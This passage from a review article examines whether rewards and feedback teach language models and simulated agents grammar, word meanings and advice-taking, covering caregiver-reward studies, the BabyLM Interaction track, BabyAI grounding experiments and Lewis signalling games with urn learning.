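They also suggest that the harmful rewards may help with something other than grammar. Models rewarded for semantic contingency used a larger share of content words, and earlier studies of real families link this kind of response to vocabulary growth. However, leaving out words like "is" and "the" also raises the share of content words, so this apparent benefit may partly reflect the same errors. Affective feedback led to longer utterances, which give more room for mistakes, but this cannot fully explain its negative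 estimate, which already adjusts for length.

None of the caregiver rewards reliably raised scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Another reward model did, but Liu and colleagues had trained it on the BLiMP and Zorro sentences themselves, labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, as an upper bound on what the method could teach. This result shows that fine-tuning can raise these scores when the reward separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It provides little evidence about learning from a caregiver, who does not have the labelled test sentences.

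### Rewards for being understood

In the caregiver studies, the model had no message to communicate. During training it completed sentences from their first word or two, and the reward model scored the results without reference to any intended meaning. Stöpler and colleagues designed a summarising task in which the speaker had a message to convey. The reward measured how closely the listener's answer to a question about the passage matched the correct one. They froze the listener so that it could not adapt to odd habits in the speaker's language.

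Before any training, the researchers tested whether the listener's success depended on grammar. They shuffled words within sentences and deleted stretches of text, and the listener's answers got steadily worse as the damage increased. But the listener usually still succeeded when they deleted every function word, such as "the" and "of", much as a parent can understand a child who leaves these words out.

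This matters once short summaries earn a bonus. The score with a length penalty was

(1 − λ) × answer quality − λ × (summary length / passage length),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that a normal summary is half as long as the passage and gives an answer quality of 0.60, while a telegraphic version is 30% as long and gives 0.55. At λ = 0.5 the normal summary scores 0.05 and the telegraphic one 0.125. With these figures the telegraphic version wins whenever λ is above 0.2, because the listener barely misses the function words.

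Accordingly, when there was no penalty, the trained speakers' summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to more than 70% and copied more of its wording. With a strong length penalty, the summaries became telegraphic. Stöpler and colleagues also tried penalizing surprisal, which measures how improbable the text is to the listener. This penalty changed the speaker's language little, because dropping "the" makes a sentence shorter but also less predictable.

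Grammar did not improve under any of these settings, whether measured by errors in the summaries or by BLiMP. The BLiMP result is hard to interpret because the speaker (a version of Google's T5 model) scored close to chance even before fine-tuning. Training also lasted only 240 steps. With a speaker trained on only 70 million tokens, the reward did not rise in any of four runs and the output soon became nonsense.

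Xu, Ralston and colleagues, in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), used a setup closer to a conversation between parent and child. The child was a GPT-2-style model with about 2.9 million parameters, trained on some 720,000 words that parents had said to infants under a year old. Google's Gemini played the parent. The two talked for 25 turns at a time in one of about 200 play scenes, such as exploring a box of textured objects. Gemini rated the intelligibility of each of the child's replies from 0 to 100, and the rating served as the child's reward.

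After the interaction, the child model was more intelligible and its speech was more like that of real children. Its scores on tests of syntax and meaning did not consistently improve over those it had reached from earlier training on a small amount of text. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for the practical use of language than for its structure.

That conclusion may be right, but the reward favoured it. Xu and colleagues told Gemini that an utterance could be intelligible without being grammatical, so the reward did little to encourage better grammar. The syntax tests were also small, and the one for plurals and past tenses used only 11 invented words. Gemini scored intelligibility in both training and evaluation. Xu and colleagues compared its ratings of 125 utterances with GPT-4's and found a correlation of 0.57, which is fair agreement, but it means that one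 model's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The likeness to child speech is better evidence, because the model was not rewarded for it.

### Teachers that compare, demonstrate and score

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The model learned both sides of the conversation, and the researchers then tried several kinds of feedback on it to improve the child's side.

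One method was DPO, which used pairs of replies. The better reply in each pair was what a real child had said to a caregiver, and the worse one was a random utterance by a child. A second version replaced the real replies with ones written by a larger model, Llama. The other method was PPO, with four different rewards. The first counted the words shared by the model's reply and one that Llama had written to the same caregiver, and the second compared the meaning of those two replies. The third was a rating from another language model. The fourth was based on the probability Llama assigned to the reply, compared with ten replies that Llama had generated.

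The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the dialogue test, the model is correct if it prefers a child's real reply to an unrelated one of the same length.

| Training | Dialogue | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64.3 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, real replies | 68.4 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
| DPO, Llama's replies | 64.9 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| PPO, shared words | 62.0 | 62.5 | 55.1 |
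| PPO, similar meaning | 61.1 | 64.7 | 56.4 |
| PPO, rating | 60.6 | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| PPO, Llama's probability | 63.7 | 63.7 | 55.1 |

Only DPO with real replies clearly improved the dialogue score, and its training pairs were built the same way as the test pairs. All four PPO rewards lowered the score. Grammar scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

DPO and PPO learned from different information, so this result doesn't show that DPO is better in general. DPO used what children really said. Two of the PPO rewards compared the model's reply with a single answer from Llama, although most questions have more than one good answer. If a mother asks "where's the kitty?", "all gone" and "under the bed" are both sensible replies, but they have no words in common. PPO training was also unstable, and Padovani and colleagues did not search extensively for good settings. DPO is also further from social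 feedback than PPO, because the learner never says anything that a listener could react to.

Ma and colleagues (2024) found a more positive result for word learning. As Padovani and colleagues describe the study, a GPT-2 student continued a text, and a teacher model that had trained for longer continued the same text. The student's reward depended on how advanced its continuation looked, judged by how many training steps a model would typically need to write it. These rounds alternated with ordinary prediction training. The student learned words better than models trained by prediction alone, as measured by the probability it assigned to test words in contexts where they belonged. However, the teacher's demonstrations could also show the student words it might never have tried, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

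In the boldest claim for efficiency, Mayer Martins and colleagues report that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of prediction. A model trained on 90 million words continued a fixed opening ("Once upon a time, in a faraway land"), and Llama 3.1 rewarded each story with a score from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. After this training, the model's stories averaged 2.3 points, slightly more than those of a model trained on 500 million words without rewards. The 410 million figure is the difference between the 500 million and 90 million words.

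The comparison is only partly fair, because the two word counts measure different things. The 1 million words were spread over 331,200 stories, or about three words per story, apparently one for each of Llama's scores. The count leaves out about 20 million words that the student wrote. It also leaves out what Llama had learned from its own enormous training data, which made the scores informative. The interaction also took more computing time, at 20 hours on a graphics processor against less than 10 for prediction on 900 million words.

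The 410 million words were repeated text. The corpus for this stage contained 90 million words, and the model went through it ten times. The 90-million-word model had therefore gone through the corpus once, and the 500-million-word model had gone through it between four and five more times. Rewards on 331,200 stories worked better than those extra passes, but this doesn't show that they would work better than 410 million words of new text.

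The reward was the sum of Llama's three scores divided by 9, plus a length bonus of 0.4 times the story's length as a fraction of 100 tokens. One extra point from Llama raised the reward as much as about 28 extra tokens. The model trained on the least text, 20 million words, increased its reward mostly by writing longer stories, and its stories hardly improved otherwise. The models trained on more text relied less on length.

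The main reservation is that Llama both rewarded the stories and graded them. A model that learns what Llama scores highly will get better grades, whether or not people would enjoy its stories more. Mayer Martins and colleagues chose and prompted Llama so that its scores would match their own impressions, but they did not have people rate the results, and they say that doing so would strengthen the work. One sign of progress that doesn't depend on Llama's grades is that accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow what is in which box as objects move. This improvement makes sense, since keeping track of things ought to help with stories.

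Entity tracking is an erratic test, however. Three of the four PPO rewards in Padovani and colleagues' study also raised scores on it, by 3 to 5 points, while the reward for shared words cut them from 31% to 16%. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the two models with the highest entity tracking scores, around 41%, were not far above chance on BLiMP. A 3-point gain on such a test needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

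### The BabyLM competition

Several of these models were entered in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers the first year with an Interaction track. In this track, entrants could use a larger teacher model to train a student model, but could not give the student the teacher's internal probabilities. The student could receive at most 100 million words from outside and generate at most 100 million of its own.

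The organisers supplied a baseline in which Llama rewrote the student's attempts to make them more grammatical and coherent. The student then learned both to predict the corrected text and to prefer it to its own version. These corrections are much more informative than a score because they show the student the right form. But Mayer Martins and colleagues found this baseline slightly worse on BLiMP than a model of the same design trained only to predict text.

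Mayer Martins and colleagues won the Interaction track with an overall average of 37.6, against 37.3 for the baseline. In the track for models trained only on text, plain GPT-2 reached 36.2, and the best baseline, which used a better design and no teacher, reached 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text. Only four teams entered the Interaction track, so there may well be a better method that nobody has tried. But at this scale, the choice of network and prediction task has made far more difference than feedback.

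Salhan and colleagues report an apparent exception. Their student model, trained on 100 million words, wrote replies in telephone conversations. A teacher improved the replies, and the student learned to prefer the improved versions. The base model scored 70.5% on BLiMP, and several fine-tuned versions scored between 75% and 76%. If feedback caused the gain, it is the clearest improvement on minimal pairs in any of these studies.

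The pattern of scores makes that doubtful. In a second experiment with a different teacher, the BLiMP score was 76.0% after the first of five rounds and 75.2% after the last, so further feedback did not help. Different training methods and teachers all ended within a point of one another, as expected if the models had started from about 75%. Versions that handled longer stretches of text scored only about 56%. A mismatch in settings between the base model and the others could easily account for a five-point difference. Testing exactly the same model before and after feedback would show whether it did.

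Salhan and colleagues judged ten of the dialogues by hand. Most were grammatical and superficially cohesive, but they failed on conciseness, appropriateness and coherence, so the student still wasn't really answering its partner.

### New grammar or safer sentences?

Apart from that doubtful exception, feedback has improved the text models produce but not their minimal-pair scores. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which sentences a model produces without changing what it has learned about grammar.

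A made-up example shows how much a reward could raise the share of grammatical output just by making familiar patterns more common. Suppose that 40% of a model's utterances follow familiar patterns such as "that is a duck", and 95% of these are grammatical. The other 60% are less familiar utterances of similar length, and 60% of these are grammatical. Overall, 74% of the output is grammatical. If a reward only reverses the proportions, so that 60% of utterances follow familiar patterns, the figure rises to 81%. This 7-point rise is about as large as the effect of structural alignment at 1 million words, but the model has not improved at either type of utterance.

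The samples from Liu and colleagues are consistent with a retreat to safe sentences, though there are far too few to prove anything. The four grammatical utterances they print for structural alignment are "so that is a duck", "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy" and "i am a monkey". The baseline's include "have you not any other little boys?"

Liu and colleagues accept that some narrowing occurred but argue that it is compatible with learning. A child who stops saying "he goed" also has a narrower repertoire. They add that the reward trained on the test sentences produced the least varied vocabulary but the largest gains on minimal pairs, so a model can lose variety and still generalise. The point is valid in principle, but this reward is a poor example because its training on the test sentences could raise the scores even if the model did not generalise.

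There is a different reason not to make too much of the minimal-pair results. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of each sentence by exp(reward / β). For a grammatical sentence y₁ and its ungrammatical partner y₂, this gives

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

The starting ratio changes only if the two rewards differ. A reward based on word classes would probably give similar scores to "the dogs in the park are jumping" and "the dog in the park are jumping", since both have the same classes in the same order. Caregivers would understand either sentence, so they might not ask for clarification after the second. Training can also change the probability that a real network assigns to sentences it never produced in training, which the formula ignores. But if the reward does not distinguish the test sentences, there is no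 particular reason to expect the test score to rise.

BLiMP and Zorro may test the wrong errors. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's grammatical errors involve leaving out something obligatory, as in "need some milk", and says that these tests don't target this kind of error. Feedback can only act directly on errors the learner makes, so a learner might stop dropping subjects and articles and still get the same BLiMP score.

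The models may therefore have learned something despite the null results, but the gains in production don't show that they learned a rule. Minimal pairs built from children's errors, such as "he a lion" and "he is a lion", would help to test for a rule if they used words and patterns that the model had seldom produced during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues propose similar tests. Comparing the rewarded model with a baseline sampled at a lower temperature would also help. Lowering this setting makes a model favour its most probable words, which would probably make its output more grammatical without any learning. If the baseline matched the rewarded model at the same level of variety, the rewarded model would have learned little from the reward beyond favouring probable words.

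### Is RLHF a model of social feedback?

All the reward-based experiments borrow from RLHF, which some researchers think resembles how children learn language. Xu and colleagues argue that RLHF requires a partner to interact with and a learner sensitive to the partner's reactions, and that young children meet both conditions. Like a child, the model gets a judgement on its whole utterance and has to work out what was good or bad about it.

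Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to much larger models. They treat RLHF as an idealised form of social feedback and compare two GPT-3 models to see what the feedback adds. GPT-3 is much more fluent than any model in the BabyLM competition, so the comparison avoids the problem of learners that can barely form a sentence, but it is not a controlled experiment on feedback.

OpenAI's published procedure for turning GPT-3 into an assistant began with supervised training on example replies that people had written. It then trained a reward model on people's rankings and used PPO. A version of GPT-3 that has been through both stages has had extra demonstrations as well as feedback, and the demonstrations alone could make it answer more like a person. OpenAI also built some of its later instruction-following models on a base trained on a large amount of computer code, so two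 models from this family may differ in their training text as well. Comparing the same model just before and just after the reward stage would isolate the effect of feedback.

The raters also wanted something different from what parents want. They ranked answers to written instructions, largely by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. GPT-3 already wrote grammatical English by then, so any improvement would mainly show how feedback changes the use of a language the model already knew, rather than how a two-year-old comes to say "I need some milk".

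The small models in Liu and colleagues' study are a better match for the child, and their reward comes from real caregivers. The reward is still idealised, because the reward model scores every utterance, while real caregivers seldom ask for clarification. The score is also always about the learner's sentence, whereas a child may hear "what?" for reasons other than grammar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that working from transcripts makes credit assignment easier in this respect, but they also point out that transcripts omit tone of voice, gaze and gesture, which could make real feedback more informative than theirs.

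These experiments show that caregivers' responses carry some information about grammar, and that a learner that gets enough of this information can use it to speak more grammatically. Whether children get enough is a separate question. The same design could address it by withholding the reward from most utterances, so that the learner is rewarded only as often as caregivers respond to children, and by adding signals unrelated to grammar.

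## How does reward for acting teach an agent what words mean?

If an agent is told to "pick up the red ball" and earns a reward only for doing so, it can learn what the words refer to without a definition. Researchers have trained simulated agents this way since at least 2017. The agents often needed hundreds of thousands of attempts or more, and they learned only as much about a word as they needed to earn the reward. Later systems can start from a language model already trained on text, so they need reward only to learn how the words connect to objects and actions.

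### A world with two colours and two shapes

Suppose that every object is a red or blue ball or box. An agent that knows no words hears "red ball", sees a red ball and a blue box, picks up the ball and receives a reward. Each word could refer to the ball's colour, its shape or nothing, and the choice would be right as long as at least one word described the ball. Of the nine possible combinations of meanings, this excludes only the one in which neither word means anything, leaving eight. Further trials with different pairs of objects narrow these down.

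| Instruction | Objects | Rewarded choice | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red ball" | red ball, blue box | red ball | 8 |
| "red ball" | red ball, blue ball | red ball | 5 |
| "red ball" | red ball, red box | red ball | 2 |
| "red" | red box, blue ball | red box | 1 |

When an agent is told to pick the "red ball" and both objects in the room are balls, it can only choose correctly if one of the words refers to colour. When both objects are red, one of the words has to refer to shape. But if "red" and "ball" always occur together, the agent could swap their meanings and still choose correctly in every room. Hearing "red" alone distinguishes the two readings, because an agent that took "red" to mean ball-shaped would pick a blue ball over a red object of another shape.

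A neural network doesn't list readings and cross them out, but a very simple policy shows how reward can have a similar effect. Give each word a link of adjustable strength to each feature (red, blue, ball, box), starting at 0. An object's score is the sum of the links between the words in the instruction and the object's features, and the scores determine the probability of each choice, as the logits did for the two-word speaker. After a choice, REINFORCE changes every link from a word in the instruction by

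step size × (reward − baseline) × (F − P),

where F is 1 if the chosen object has the feature and 0 if not, and P is the probability, before the choice, of picking an object with that feature.

With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the first reward raises the links from both words to both red and ball to 0.25. The reward doesn't indicate which word or feature earned it, so all four links get equal credit. The agent learns only from features that differ between the objects. In the second room both objects are balls, so F and P are both 1 for ball and its links stay at 0.25, while the links to red rise to 0.38.

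At this point "ball" draws the agent to red things as strongly as "red" does. If it now hears "blue ball" and sees a red ball and a blue ball, it has a 68% chance of picking the red one. If it does so and gets no reward, the link from "ball" to red falls to 0.23, while the link from "red" stays at 0.38 because that word was not in the instruction. Over many instructions, "ball" is used with red and blue objects equally often, so its links to colour tend to cancel out. "Red" keeps its link because it is always used with red objects.

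### Learning from pixels

The agent in this example can already recognise colours and shapes, and it chooses in a single step. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that had to learn to recognise them from only the pixels of a simulated room. After receiving a one-word instruction, it had to walk to one of two objects, earning 1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. The 59 instruction words covered shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and shades.

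The agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes with reward alone. It began to learn when Hermann and colleagues added other training objectives, such as predicting the next image from its own movement and predicting the words of the instruction from what it saw. These objectives gave it something to learn at every step, whereas reward came only when it reached an object. But predicting the instruction from the scene can also teach the agent what words refer to, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the vocabulary came from reward.

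Much of the early difficulty had little to do with language. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words to agents that already knew no words, two words ("ball" and "tv") or 20 other words. The agents that knew two words learned much faster than those that knew none, and the agents that knew 20 learned faster still. Knowing two words probably helped because those agents could already see objects and steer towards them.

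The words an agent already knows also affect how it interprets a new word that could refer to either colour or shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly tended to treat the new word as a colour word. Young children usually assume that a new word refers to shape.

### The cost in episodes

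Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) measured how much training such learning takes in *BabyAI*, a set of 19 levels in a flat grid world with instructions in a small subset of English, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". Some agents learned from a reward that they earned only for completing the whole task, and that was larger if they finished sooner. Others learned by imitating demonstrations from a hand-written program. The table gives the number of episodes or demonstrations an agent needed to reach 99% success.

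| Task, in a single room | Episodes with reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 16,000–17,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
| Go to the red ball among varied objects | 261,000–334,000 | 50,000–62,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 903,000–1,114,000 | 149,000–193,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 2,186,000–2,727,000 | 245,000–323,000 |

Going to the red ball requires no language, since the target never changes. Following the instruction roughly tripled the number of episodes needed, though some of that increase may come from having to recognise more kinds of target.

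A human teacher could not supply this much feedback. If a person took ten seconds to judge each attempt, a million would take almost four months without a break. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training with a real person would require methods at least a thousand times more efficient.

They found that the agent needed fewer demonstrations, about 100,000, to learn to go to a named object when the program demonstrated only tasks the agent had just failed. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) then made learning from reward up to three times as efficient with three small changes to the network. This gain was useful but far smaller than a thousandfold.

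### Shortcuts and held-out combinations

An agent can earn full reward while ignoring any word that never changes the right action, so a high success rate doesn't prove that it understands every word. In the easiest BabyAI level, the room contains one object, so the agent can succeed every time without using the instruction. If every task is to pick something up, reward can't teach the agent what "pick up" means. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) notes that agents often don't need the full instructions to solve the underlying task, although the instructions may help them learn it.

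Partial shortcuts are harder to notice. Suppose that in nine rooms out of ten the wrong object differs from the target in colour, and in the tenth it differs only in shape. An agent that ignores shape words gets the first nine right and guesses in the tenth, so it averages 95%. Reward also does little to correct this, because only one room in ten gives the agent any information about shape words.

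Researchers expose shortcuts by testing agents on word combinations left out of training. An agent might learn "red box" and "blue ball", then have to find a "red ball". Hermann and colleagues held out about 10% of the colour–shape pairs. In the test, both the target and the wrong object came from held-out pairs, so the agent could not succeed by rejecting whichever object looked familiar. Agents passed even if they had only received two-word phrases, which means they had separated the colour word from the shape word themselves.

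In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) included test rooms where the wrong object shared the target's colour and others where it shared its shape, so an agent had to use both the colour word and the shape word. In a simulated 3D room, agents chose correctly 97% of the time.

They tested verbs in a similar way. An agent learned to find every object in a set but lift only some of them, and it then lifted the others almost perfectly when told to. An agent that had learned to lift every object but put only some of them on a bed or tray placed the rest correctly more than 90% of the time.

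"Not" was much harder. Agents learned to follow instructions like "find [something that is] not a box" for a limited set of objects, then had to apply "not" to other objects whose names they knew. After training with 6 objects, they were right only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training objects and 78% with 100. The agents with 6 objects had scored 100% in training, so their reward did not reveal that they had misunderstood the word. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents treated "not a box" as a label for the other objects in the training set.

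Generalisation also depended on what the agent saw. In a smaller version of the putting task, agents in the 3D room scored 63% on new combinations, while agents that saw a grid world from above scored 40%, although both were nearly perfect in training. Keeping the grid view centred on the agent raised the grid-world score to 60%.

In a separate comparison on colours and shapes, agents that moved around scored 100% on new combinations, while a network trained to label still images scored 80%. The difference could come from the variety of views rather than from using reward instead of labels, because the network saw one distant image per instruction and the agents saw many from different positions.

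### Starting from a language model

Agents trained from scratch understand only the words and phrasings they have practised. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, addressed this by passing each instruction through BERT, a language model Google had trained on a large amount of text. They kept BERT's weights fixed so it would not lose its general knowledge by overfitting to a few commands. They then used reward to train the rest of the agent to see and act, using only template commands such as "Put a mug on the tray".

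The agents then received instructions that people had typed, such as "place mug in the basket", including some with misspellings. In the object-finding task, the templates contained 82 different words and the human instructions contained 557. Agents with BERT followed the human instructions well above chance without further training, while conventional agents performed poorly.

How well the agent handled new phrasing depended on how it encoded the words. With only a fixed representation of each word, it could follow "Find a vehicle" after learning "Find a car", but it failed when the phrasing changed more, as from "Put the dish on the tray" to "Put a plate on the container". With BERT's full output, which represents each word in its context, it handled both. Hill and colleagues report that their best agent did as well as people carrying out the same kinds of instructions, though they compared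 it with only five people.

BERT had learned from text that a cup is much like a mug, so reward only had to connect one of the words to the object. In systems like this, most knowledge of words comes from predicting text. Words may still lose their ordinary meanings if later training on reward also changes the language model.

### Learning to take advice

The reward for following an instruction depends on what the instruction says, whereas advice doesn't change the task or its reward. "The yellow ones are deadly" helps a player win a game, but the player could also find this out by touching one. The learner has to discover that using advice increases its reward.

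Learning from language feedback can take far fewer attempts than learning from reward alone. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with a hidden sequence of correct steps. If there are four steps with ten options each, a learner told only whether the whole sequence is right or wrong may need 10,000 attempts. If it is told which step was the first mistake, it needs at most 37, and if it is also told the correction, at most five. After seeing the full solution, it needs one. These reductions depend on the learner being able to interpret the feedback, which the analysis assumes.

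In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) used reward to improve this ability. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children and means learning how to learn from other people. The student was Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google, and the teacher could be an unchanged copy of the same model, given the correct answer. They discussed a competition maths problem for up to four turns, and the student earned a reward if it reached the right answer.

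The student held eight conversations about each problem. Training made the student's turns more likely if they came from conversations that earned more reward than the group's average, and less likely if they came from the others. The student received no specific reward for listening. But if it solved a problem more often when it used the teacher's hints, training would reinforce using them.

Cook and colleagues compared this student with one trained by reward to solve problems in a single turn. Both did about equally well on the first attempt, but the student trained in conversation improved more as the teacher gave feedback, and kept improving for up to ten turns. Training on maths also helped the student use feedback on programming problems, and vice versa.

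Copying is unlikely to fully explain how the student earned its reward, although a teacher that knows the answer might give it away. Cook and colleagues also tested the student with a simulated user that revealed a maths problem one piece at a time, giving facts about the problem but no hints about the answer. The original model solved 62.7% of these problems, the student trained in single turns 63.7%, and the student trained in conversation 69.9%. The original model solved 92.0% when the first message contained the whole problem, so training in conversation closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two formats.

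The student was slow to learn from reward to ask questions, so Cook and colleagues first trained it to imitate dialogues in which useful questions replaced some of its wrong answers. The student kept this habit when it was then trained on reward. When the simulated user revealed problems piece by piece, this student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification.

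Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built the ability to use advice into their model. They asked 120 people and a computer model to learn simple video games with unknown rules, with or without a written message from an earlier player. The model maintained a set of candidate rule books and judged each one by

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules).

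The language model Llama supplied the middle term, the probability that a player who believed those rules would write that message. Suppose the learning model initially assigns equal probability to yellow squares being deadly or harmless. If a player who thinks they are deadly is ten times as likely to write "avoid yellow" as one who thinks they are harmless, the message raises the odds that they are deadly to 10 to 1 before the learning model has touched anything.

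Advice from human players reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The model's messages also helped people. In another experiment, ten models in a chain each played two lives and passed a message to the next. Later models outperformed the first in eight of the ten games. The first model had already mastered the other two, which left little room for improvement.

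False advice did lasting damage, partly because a player who avoids something gets no evidence about it. In the first three episodes, a person and a model that had been falsely warned about green blocks never touched them, while other players touched them about five times.

These results show how valuable advice can be, but they don't show that reward can teach an agent to use it, because the model's knowledge of language came from Llama and the researchers specified how it weighs evidence. The kind of transfer also differed, since Cook and colleagues' student applied a skill to new kinds of problems, while the messages in Colas and colleagues' study gave a game's next player facts about that game.

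### Acting and describing at the same time

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to speak as well as listen. In one task, four agents had to catch two prey on a grid, and each could see only the squares around it. A hand-written program described what each agent saw, using a tiny language of phrases like "Prey North". The agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions while learning to hunt from a shared reward.

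These agents outperformed agents that invented their own codes in all five tasks. Learning the language even helped agents that never sent a message, which suggests that describing a scene taught them to notice what mattered in it. The agents also adapted fairly well to unfamiliar partners who had learned the same language. When researchers typed a message that prey was to the north, an agent became more likely to go north, though the effect was less clear for "west".

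These agents learned from reward how to act on words, but not what to call things. They learned to describe what they saw by predicting the correct description. The program's descriptions included only what was useful for the task, so the agents did not have to work out what was worth saying. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that learning a language can help agents cooperate, but little evidence that these agents would have learned the language by cooperating.

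## Can reward produce a language between agents that start with none?

Toquebiau and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made language to learn. Other researchers give agents only meaningless signals and a shared reward, and the agents often settle on meanings for the signals. Mathematicians have proved that this will happen in the simplest case, and neural networks can develop signals for communicating about photographs. But the resulting codes are usually unlike human languages. Many have no parts that work like words, and some work only with the partner that helped develop them.

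### Lewis's signalling game

In the signalling game, which David Lewis described in 1969, a speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and if the listener chooses it, both players earn a reward of 1, whichever signal the speaker sent. Otherwise both earn 0. In a reference game, the state is the target and the right act is to pick it out.

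A signalling system is a pair of strategies that always earns the reward. The speaker uses a different signal for each state, and the listener responds to each signal with the right act. The smallest version of the game, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls the atomic 2-game, has two equally likely states and two signals, A and B. It has two signalling systems, because A can mean state 1 and B state 2, or the other way round. The players can use either, as long as they both use the same one. With eight states and eight signals, there are 40,320 signalling systems.

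The players can also fail to communicate at all. When the speaker picks signals without regard to the state and the listener ignores them, neither player can do better by changing alone. The listener would learn nothing by paying attention, and choosing signals more carefully wouldn't affect what the listener does. Game theorists call this situation total pooling.

### How two urns of balls become a code

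Alvin Roth and Ido Erev studied a simple learning rule in the 1990s. An agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to 1 plus the total reward that option has earned. We can picture this rule with urns. The speaker has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The listener has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, and if they fail, the urns stay the same.

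Suppose the state is 1, the speaker draws A, and the listener draws act 1. The speaker's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, so the probability of saying A in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The listener's probability of answering A with act 1 also rises to 2/3.

The next time state 1 occurs, the players have a 61% chance of success:

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18.

In state 2 their chance of success falls from 50% to 42%, because the speaker still says A half the time and the listener now tends to respond to A with act 1. But in state 2 A now succeeds one time in three and B one time in two, so 60% of the successes will come from B. These successes add B balls to the speaker's urn for state 2, and the players start to develop a code in which A means state 1 and B means state 2.

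Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that this works when there are two equally likely states. With probability 1, the share of successful plays approaches 100%, and each of the two signalling systems is equally likely to emerge.

The proof uses the balls in the speaker's urns to measure how much the signals depend on the state:

(A in urn 1 × B in urn 2) − (B in urn 1 × A in urn 2).

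This quantity is 0 when the signals carry no information, and in the example the first success raises it to 1. Argiento and colleagues replace the counts with shares of all the speaker's balls and show that, on average, learning moves the result further from 0, whether it is already positive or negative. They also show that the players have no chance of staying at 0 forever.

The theorem concerns the long run and does not give the speed of learning. Each new ball changes the probabilities less as the urns fill up, and in an urn of 1,000 balls the change is less than a tenth of a percentage point. People can also learn to signal in the two-state game. Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, cites experiments by Andreas Blume and colleagues in which the behavior of players who saw only their own payoffs was consistent with this kind of learning.

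### Why three states are harder than two

With three or more states, the players can get stuck with an only partly informative code. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example. The speaker uses signal 1 for states 1 and 2, and signal 2 or 3 for state 3. The listener responds to signal 1 with act 1 half the time and act 2 the other half, and to signals 2 and 3 with act 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two states, so their overall success rate is 2/3.

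This is partial pooling, in which several states share one signal while other states have signals of their own. A spare signal is available, but neither player can use it successfully alone. If the speaker starts using signal 2 for state 2, the listener still responds with act 3, and the success rate falls to 1/2 until the listener changes too.

A theorem in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) explains why urn learners avoid this trap when there are only two equally likely states. Learners cannot keep using a signal for a state if that state also has a second signal and the first signal also covers another state. With two states, if A covered both and B remained in use, at least one state would have both signals, so its use of A would die out. The rule does not exclude the code in the three-state example, because the states that share signal 1 have no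 other signal, and signals 2 and 3 cover only state 3. The theorem shows that urn learners have a positive probability of ending up with such a code.

Barrett and Zollman report how often urn learners failed in 1,000 simulated runs of a million plays each, with equally likely states.

| States and signals | Runs that failed | Success rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 67% |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 75% |
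| 8 | 59.4% | mostly 75–87.5% |

Most of these codes are still useful. With eight states, guessing would succeed only 12.5% of the time, and no run ended below 50%.

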